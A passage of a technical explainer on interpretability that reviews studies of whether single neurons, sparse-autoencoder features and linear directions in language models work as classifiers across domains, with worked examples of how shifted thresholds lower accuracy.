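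In Gemma 2, a newer model than BERT, one gap between a probe and single features in the training domain led to several different gaps in new domains. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the model represents a question as answerable from the text it has been given. The paper compared a probe on the model's hidden state with single features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the hidden state with a few active directions at a time. These features are directions rather than neurons, but the comparison has the same form as one between a probe and a single neuron.

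The best features were about 80% accurate on the dataset used for training, and the full probe was about 90% accurate. Some features matched the full probe on another set of questions about short passages, but the features did badly on yes/no questions. The full probe did badly on questions about celebrities, while a few features did well. Adding more features raised accuracy on the training dataset but did not improve on the best single feature on the other datasets.

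Heindrich and colleagues also found features that worked well on the difficult datasets but that a search on the training data had not selected. Similarly, the BERT neuron with the highest accuracy on film reviews may not transfer best, and finding the one that does would require labels from other domains.

Smaller classifiers do not generally transfer better. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), logistic regression on the ordinary activations usually beat probes on sparse-autoencoder features across eight datasets with altered test texts. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) report in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* that neurons that predict errors in larger language models can also fail in new subjects.

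The available figures allow a rough guess for frozen BERT. A neuron that is 67% accurate in its original domain will probably not do much better in a new one, while Valipour and colleagues' last-layer classifier averaged 77.4% in new product categories. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the models and reviews differ, but they suggest that the best neuron would be around ten points less accurate than the full layer even if it lost no accuracy in the new domain.

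### How a shifted threshold lowers accuracy

A fixed threshold can fail in a new domain even if the neuron still separates the classes, and the loss of accuracy depends on how far the neuron's values shift. Suppose the neuron's values in film reviews follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 for unfavourable reviews and another with a mean of 2 for favourable ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are balanced, the best threshold is 1, halfway between the means, and it classifies 84% of reviews correctly.

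Now suppose that every value is 1 higher in product reviews, perhaps because the neuron also responds to product names. The averages become 1 and 3, but the threshold is still 1. The classifier gets 98% of the favourable reviews right but only 50% of the unfavourable ones, so overall accuracy falls to 74%.

Adding 1 to every value does not change the order of the reviews, so the AUROC (called AUC in the study of machine-written text) stays at 92%.

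In general, let d be the distance between the class averages and s the amount by which both move, measured in standard deviations. With balanced classes and a threshold halfway between the original averages,

accuracy = ½ × [Φ(d/2 − s) + Φ(d/2 + s)]

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Only the accuracy depends on s. The table applies the formulas to the example and to neurons as accurate as frozen BERT's best dimension and the 2017 sentiment neuron were on IMDB.

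| Neuron | AUROC | No shift | Shift of 0.5 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT's best dimension (d = 0.88) | 73% | 67% | 65% | 61% | 53% |
| The example (d = 2) | 92% | 84% | 81% | 74% | 58% |
| The 2017 sentiment neuron (d = 2.85) | 98% | 92% | 90% | 83% | 64% |

A small shift lowers accuracy only a little. With a shift of 1, the weakest neuron loses the fewest points, but its accuracy also started closest to chance. It keeps 62% of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 78% for the sentiment neuron. With a shift of 2, it does little better than guessing.

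Nobody seems to have measured s for sentiment neurons in BERT, though Bolukbasi and colleagues' data suggest that such shifts are possible. They compared each neuron's ten highest values in one collection with its ten highest in another. In 62% of comparisons, all ten values from one collection were higher than all ten from the other. But extreme values don't reliably indicate averages, and the collections differed in size.

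Larger models provide clearer evidence. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained all-neuron probes to recognise correct medical answers in textbook style, then tested them on the same content in other styles. AUROC fell by an average of about 0.10. The best cut-off moved much more. For Llama-3-8B, it was a probability of 0.64 for textbook style, 0.97 for a patient's wording, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual language.

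The researchers found each of these cut-offs on only 200 texts, using the test labels, so the exact values are uncertain. But the other three models showed similar swings. An all-neuron probe can evidently have the same problem, because the shifts in its many inputs can add up instead of cancelling out.

Unlabelled texts from the new domain are sometimes enough to correct the threshold, and the transfer still counts as zero-shot because it uses no labels from that domain. In the example, the neuron's activation averages 2 across product reviews if half of them are favourable, and setting the threshold to 2 restores the accuracy of 84%. Standardising the activation separately in each domain, as Singh and colleagues did for languages, has the same effect.

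This correction relies on both domains having a similar mix of labels. If 80% of the product reviews are favourable, their average is 2.6, and a threshold of 2.6 would misclassify about a third of the favourable reviews. Without labels, a researcher can't easily tell whether the average rose because the neuron shifted or because customers were happier.

Training on several domains is another solution, but only for a classifier with more than one neuron. Suppose neuron A responds to sentiment and to the kind of product, while neuron B responds only to the kind of product. A classifier that uses both can subtract B from A to isolate the sentiment. Reviews from a single product category don't teach it to do this, because B hardly varies among them, but reviews from three categories can. This may partly explain why Valipour and colleagues' last-layer classifier improved from 77.4% to 82.1% when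 they trained it on three categories, although it also had three times as many reviews to learn from. A single-neuron classifier has no second neuron to subtract, so more training domains can only help it find a better neuron or a better compromise for the threshold.

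## Do larger language models have general-purpose neurons, or general-purpose directions?

Larger language models have single neurons that track a broad property of text, such as whether it is in French. For subtler concepts, directions have worked better. Small groups of neurons can predict when a model has answered a factual question wrongly, but similar groups mostly fail when the kind of task changes. Removing one direction takes away most of a model's ability to judge the sentiment of film reviews, although tests on other kinds of text have given mixed results.

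The models in this section are generative models that predict the next token, whereas BERT predicts masked ones. Most of them are also dozens of times larger than BERT-base. Studying them can help show whether the weakness of BERT's single neurons is specific to BERT. The neurons discussed here are all feed-forward units, which are more likely than hidden-state dimensions to correspond to concepts.

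### A neuron for French

Gurnee and colleagues trained k-sparse probes for over 100 features in seven models from the Pythia family. The models range from 70 million parameters and 12,288 feed-forward units to 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 units. The features included parts of speech, programming languages and the occupations of named people.

To choose neurons, they first kept only those with the largest gaps between class means. Then they trained a probe on those, kept the neurons with the largest weights, and repeated this with a smaller limit each time, from 256 neurons down to one. For small sets, they also used an optimisation method that can find a provably optimal set among the neurons that survived the first step.

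To find neurons for languages, they averaged each neuron's activation over excerpts from European parliamentary proceedings. One neuron was active on French tokens and very little else. When they set it to zero in the smallest model, prediction loss rose by an average of 8% on French text and barely changed on other text. In the largest model, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

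This is better evidence for a general-purpose neuron than anything from frozen BERT, because the neuron both identifies the language and contributes to the model's predictions. But French is easy to detect because almost every token in a French text is evidence of it, whereas a review's verdict may appear in one phrase. The researchers also warn that a probe could detect the shared style and topics of parliamentary speeches instead of the language.

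They don't claim to have proved that the neuron responds only to French. It also activates on French names in other languages, and it might respond to something too rare to show up in a sample. Other neurons turned out not to match their labels. One that seemed to detect ice hockey players was apparently a neuron for Canada. Another identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 95%, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the full text. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which had been too rare among the probe's negative examples to lower the score.

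### Superposition

Many neurons in Pythia's early layers respond to a large number of unrelated phrases. Gurnee and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own combination of neurons.

They looked for neurons that detect 21 two-word phrases whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security". For each phrase, they found many neurons that almost perfectly separated examples containing the phrase from examples containing only one of its words. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also activated for many other kinds of phrases. In the smallest model, a neuron that had seemed to detect "prime factors" also responded to "International Coven", and most of its strongest activations were on a fragment of certain German words.

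Adding the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" from everything else the researchers observed, nearly without error. To see how this can work, suppose each neuron has a value of 1 on "social security" and on 1,000 other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else, so a threshold of 2 always separates them. A classifier using only one of the neurons would be wrong about 1,000 phrases. Summing neurons suits phrases because two different ones can't normally end at the same token, so the neurons rarely have to represent two at once.

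Even here, individual neurons are not arbitrary directions. The 50 best neurons were more accurate detectors than the 50 best random combinations of neurons, which agrees with the mathematical argument that the architecture favours the axes of feed-forward units.

A probe on several neurons can outperform a probe on one even without superposition. For example, a model could represent "living female footballer" with three neurons that each respond to only one property (being alive, being female or playing football). A probe would do well with all three neurons but badly with any one of them.

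Larger models represented features with fewer neurons on average, but the pattern varied. Only larger models had an accurate single neuron for some facts about people and some kinds of context, while results for parts of speech and two-word phrases barely changed with model size. A larger model can also split a broad feature among several narrower neurons. For example, it might replace one neuron for words in capitals with separate ones for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting. Its best single neuron for capitals would then be less accurate than the smaller model's, so we have no good reason to expect general-purpose neurons to appear just because a model is bigger.

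Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a "falsehood" neuron, using true and false statements of fact, and did not find one. Their probe's accuracy kept improving as they added neurons and reached 90% only with about 1,024. They suspect that even that probe detected surprising completions rather than falsehood.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, had more success with a related concept, hallucination, which is when a model produces a plausible but false answer. They asked six models each TriviaQA question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every feed-forward unit, they measured its share of the layer's output while the model was producing the answer:

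contribution of neuron j = |a_j w_j| / |h|

Here a_j is the neuron's activation, w_j is the vector it multiplies to give the neuron's contribution to the layer's output, h is the layer's total feed-forward output, and the bars denote length. An L1-regularised probe on these contributions then selected the "H-neurons", usually less than 0.1% of all neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, it selected about nine of 458,752.

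The researchers tested the probes on new TriviaQA questions and, without refitting, on three other datasets. NQ-Open has general questions, BioASQ has biomedical ones, and NonExist has questions about things the researchers invented. Half the answers in each test were wrong, so chance accuracy is 50%.

| Test questions | H-neurons, average of six models | H-neurons, range | Random neurons, average |
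|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 78.8% | 70.1–83.6% | 62.4% |
| NQ-Open | 68.8% | 63.3–71.5% | 57.2% |
| BioASQ | 71.4% | 66.0–75.5% | 58.3% |
| NonExist | 80.9% | 43.1–96.7% | 62.3% |

The probes mostly transfer zero-shot with a fixed threshold, keeping about 65% of their above-chance accuracy on NQ-Open and 74% on BioASQ. The clear failure is Llama-3.1-8B, whose probe did worse than guessing on the invented subjects. The comparison lacks an all-neuron probe, so it doesn't show how much information the small sets of neurons leave out.

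Vaddi and Vaddi then tried a similar method on six much more varied tasks, using five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained an L1-regularised probe on each task and tested each probe on all six. The table gives the AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones, where chance is 0.5.

| Training task | Same task | Average of the other five | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
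| General questions (TriviaQA) | 0.861 | 0.589 | 0.634 (moral) |
| Legal holdings | 0.796 | 0.570 | 0.698 (science) |
| Financial sentiment | 0.811 | 0.555 | 0.602 (moral) |
| School science | 0.802 | 0.584 | 0.722 (legal) |
| Moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.575 | 0.618 (financial) |
| Code vulnerabilities | 0.585 | 0.507 | 0.542 (science) |
| Average | 0.783 | 0.563 | |

AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.563 on average, and fell considerably in all five models. A shifted threshold can't explain the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks didn't consistently grow or shrink with model size, though the range of sizes was narrow.

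In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) trained separate probes on three sets of factual questions (TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open) in Gemma 3 4B and in a medical version of it. The probes again predicted which answers were wrong, with AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.97, using only 2 to 9 neurons each.

But the choice of neurons was far from unique. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers resampled the training data, the average Jaccard index between selections was 0.45 to 0.69. The selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and no neuron was common to all three.

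Cavus and colleagues cite Gurnee's study when describing research that typically uses L1-regularised probes or compares activations between classes. But Gurnee's study mainly used the stepwise method described above, so its results don't necessarily share the instability of L1 selection. Gurnee and colleagues do warn that any search for the smallest adequate set of neurons can miss neurons that duplicate one another.

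### Why the results disagree

The three studies differ in several ways that affect transfer:

| | Gao and colleagues | Vaddi and Vaddi | Cavus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Factual questions from four sources | Six different kinds of task | Factual questions from three sources |
| "Hallucination" in training | Wrong in all ten answers | Wrong answer | Wrong in all ten answers |
| Neuron's contribution | Relative to the layer's output | Not divided by the layer's output | Relative to the layer's output |
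| Result in new domains | 63–76% accuracy on NQ-Open and BioASQ | Average AUROC of 0.563 | AUROC of 0.626–0.868 |

The choice of tasks is probably the main reason for the disagreement. Trivia and biomedical questions both require the model to recall a fact, and a wrong answer is usually an invented one. Misjudging the tone of a financial report or overlooking a fault in a program is a different kind of mistake. Vaddi and Vaddi count all of these as hallucinations and conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. Their results fit at least as well with the simpler idea that different kinds of error have different causes.

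Answer habits could also contribute. Suppose a model answers "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another. Most of its errors in the first task will be "yes" answers, so a probe could predict them by detecting "yes". In the second task, the same probe would pick out mostly correct answers and score below chance. Vaddi and Vaddi found below-chance scores like this, including an AUROC of 0.210 for a probe trained on code and tested on moral judgements. They interpret this as neurons playing opposite roles in the two domains, but they don't rule out answer habits, and some of their test sets had as few as 26 examples.

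In Cavus's study, the BioASQ and NQ-Open probes selected no neurons in common, yet each ranked the other dataset's answers better than chance. The lack of overlap is weaker evidence against a shared signal than it looks. L1 regularization tends to keep only one of several correlated neurons, so two probes can select different neurons that carry much the same information.

Those transfer results also include a real example of the threshold problem. If the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, we can use its AUROC to calculate how accurate it could be with the best threshold. The table compares that accuracy with the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers) that Cavus and colleagues report.

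| Trained on → tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy implied by the AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA → BioASQ | 0.868 | 78% | 79% |
| TriviaQA → NQ-Open | 0.721 | 65% | 66% |
| NQ-Open → TriviaQA | 0.684 | 62% | 63% |
| NQ-Open → BioASQ | 0.809 | 54% | 73% |
| BioASQ → TriviaQA | 0.626 | 50% | 59% |
| BioASQ → NQ-Open | 0.646 | 50% | 60% |

The threshold transferred almost perfectly in the first three cases but failed in the last three. The probe trained on BioASQ was no better than guessing on either of the other datasets, although it still ranked their answers better than chance.

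It is also unclear whether the selected neurons cause hallucination. Gao and colleagues found that amplifying them generally made models more compliant, for instance more willing to accept a false premise or a harmful instruction. Vaddi and Vaddi set their neurons to zero and found no significant change in the rate of wrong answers. In Gemma, Cavus and colleagues suppressed nine neurons, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing neurons that cause hallucination should have raised accuracy, yet they count the fall as confirmation of a causal role. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, so part of the fall may not be specific to the selected neurons.

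None of the three studies reports how well a single neuron performs alone. The obvious one to test is unit 4,146 in layer 16 of Gemma, which the probes selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, and again for BioASQ in the medical model. The studies also don't compare their sparse probes with a probe that uses every neuron in the new domains. The sparse probes may therefore have failed on moral judgements because the selected neurons are limited, or because the whole network's signal doesn't transfer.

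### One direction for sentiment

A direction can also serve as a one-number classifier if we apply a threshold to its weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates. This requires thousands of weights, while a neuron requires none, but the concept doesn't need its own coordinate.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, looked for such a direction in Pythia and several other generative models. They wrote short film reviews from a template in which only an adjective and a verb changed, and fitted the direction to the hidden states at the adjectives. One method was a logistic-regression probe. Another, k-means, divided the states into two clusters without labels. A third, distributed alignment search, looked for the direction that most affected the model's next word when the researchers swapped its value between a favourable and an unfavourable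 review.

They then made the same kind of swap in pairs of new texts and counted how often the model's prediction changed from positive to negative or the reverse. These are the results for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters:

| How they found the direction | Predictions flipped, template reviews | Predictions flipped, Stanford sentiment phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
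| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

A direction learned from a few dozen adjectives affected the model's output on real phrases. The large differences between methods show that a direction that separates the classes well is not necessarily the best one for changing the output.

The researchers also tested what happens without the direction. On the Stanford sentences, they fixed every hidden state's value along the direction at its average, so that it no longer varied with the text. If d is a direction of length 1 and a is the average of h · d over a dataset, the edit to a hidden state h is

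h_new = h − (h · d − a) d

For example, if h = (2, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and a = 0.5, then h · d = 2 and h_new = (1.1, −0.2). Both coordinates change, whereas ablating a single neuron changes only one.

They removed the sentiment direction at every token and layer of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used only texts the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62% on the Stanford sentences and 57% on IMDB reviews. Chance is 50%, so the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on the sentences and 86% on the reviews. Removing random directions instead lowered accuracy on the Stanford sentences by less than one percentage point.

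Deleting the 2017 sentiment neuron had a much weaker effect, lowering a classifier's score by at most 0.66 points. The two tests differ, however, because Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only after the network had read the text. Removing a direction throughout the computation gives later layers less chance to recover the information from elsewhere.

Part of the sentiment information was stored at punctuation. Removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy on the Stanford sentences from 100% to 82%. As with BERT, a classifier's result can therefore depend on which tokens it reads.

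The evidence for transfer is fairly narrow, because the template reviews, the Stanford sentences and IMDB are all about films. Tigges and colleagues also examined ordinary web text, where extreme values along the direction usually matched GPT-4's labels for the tokens' sentiment. But most tokens had middling values and were neutral. This tested the sentiment of single words in context, which is easier to judge than whether a customer recommends a product.

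### Sentiment and valence under transfer

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, derived a direction for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) without any positive or negative labels. Radwan averaged a model's hidden states over roughly 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then took the direction along which the nine averages differed most.

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this axis classified the Stanford sentences with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained on 6,920 labelled sentences. Radwan describes this as 93% of the supervised performance. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the share is 83% (0.272/0.328), which is still impressive because the passages were not film reviews and carried no sentiment labels. But the method performed at chance when the emotion words alone replaced the passages. In Qwen3-8B, it worked near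 the last layer but not in the middle of the network.

Setting each hidden state's value along the axis to zero lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in Llama, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B. Doing the same with random directions lowered it by at most 0.88 points on average. Only Qwen3-8B fell close to chance, so Llama evidently represents a good deal of sentiment outside this axis.

Radwan also reports that one sentiment classifier works on text, images, sounds and recordings of brain activity. In this case, Radwan reuses only the rule that converts a position along the direction into a positive or negative label, and fits a new direction for each kind of input, using valence labels for the brain recordings. The method performed at or near chance in seven tests on concepts that are categories rather than scales, so sentiment may be unusually well suited to a single direction.

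The random directions in these experiments are a weaker control than they seem. Removing a direction takes out only the part of the hidden state that lies along it. In a 4,096-dimensional hidden state, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared length on average. A sentiment direction may account for far more, so removing it could do more damage simply because it changes the hidden state more.

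In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in two small Qwen2.5 models. They found eight emotion directions, removed the space these span, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing random spaces. They adjusted the removals so that both changed the hidden state by the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion space lowered accuracy by 2.39 points more than removing a random one in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger. On the Stanford sentences, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

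These effects are much smaller than Radwan's, but Khan and colleagues edited one layer instead of all of them, and chose directions for emotions rather than for sentiment itself. Still, their results suggest that the large drops elsewhere may come partly from the size of the edit. The same directions were good for prediction, since probes using only the eight emotion scores classified tweets with 89% and 91% accuracy.

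Their transfer test is the closest in this group to the question about BERT. They trained classifiers on film-review sentences or tweets and applied them unchanged to 20,000 Amazon reviews. Each classifier combined the emotion scores with the model's margin, which is how much more probable the word "positive" is than "negative" in the model's output. These classifiers were more accurate than the model's uncorrected answers, but not consistently more accurate than a classifier that used the margin alone. Most of the benefit therefore came from adjusting the cut-off on the model's output, and the emotion directions added little reliable improvement in the new domain.

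### Neurons as parts of a circuit

Other work from 2026 makes a stronger case for neurons, although it is about how groups of neurons carry out a computation. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for the network's behaviour on a particular task. Many researchers had started building circuits from learned features instead of neurons because they thought neurons were too entangled to interpret.

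Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, challenge that view. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, as in "The parents are". They estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the top contributors and replaced the activations of the rest with averages. They also did the reverse, replacing the top contributors' activations with averages and leaving the rest unchanged.

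About 200 feed-forward units, counting a unit once for each token position where it matters, were almost enough to reproduce the model's preference. Setting those units to their average values removed nearly all of that preference. Circuits built from learned features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by using the feed-forward block's output, which has the same coordinates as the hidden state. Circuits in those coordinates needed about 100 times as many units.

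Arora and colleagues also found a single neuron with a large effect. They gave the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state by changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23. This is better causal evidence for one neuron than anything found in BERT, but the questions all follow one pattern, and they didn't test whether the neuron could classify other text.

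Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of the features transcoders learn closely resemble single neurons. A transcoder is a second network trained to imitate a feed-forward block with only a few features active at a time. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, features that nearly matched a single neuron made up 6–37% of the transcoder's features, depending on model size, but accounted for 58–83% of all activations. They were also the features most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

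The same study shows why this doesn't make a neuron a good general-purpose classifier. Neurons achieved an average AUROC of 0.988 at detecting 1,500 two-word phrases, but the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase for 76% of the phrases. If the scores follow bell curves, an AUROC of 0.988 means about 95% accuracy on balanced examples. If a phrase occurs once in 100,000 tokens, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of other tokens produces about 5,000 false alarms for each real occurrence.

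Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a learned feature's, but its weaker ones were more mixed. A single-neuron classifier has to use both, while an explanation of one answer can concentrate on the strong activations.

Within a circuit, other neurons can compensate for an ambiguous one. Gurnee and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron that represents one feature of Python code and another of romance novels. The rest of the network can easily distinguish the two because it also represents the type of text. A classifier that uses only this neuron lacks that context, so it would look like a perfect detector if tested only on Python files but would make errors on romance novels.
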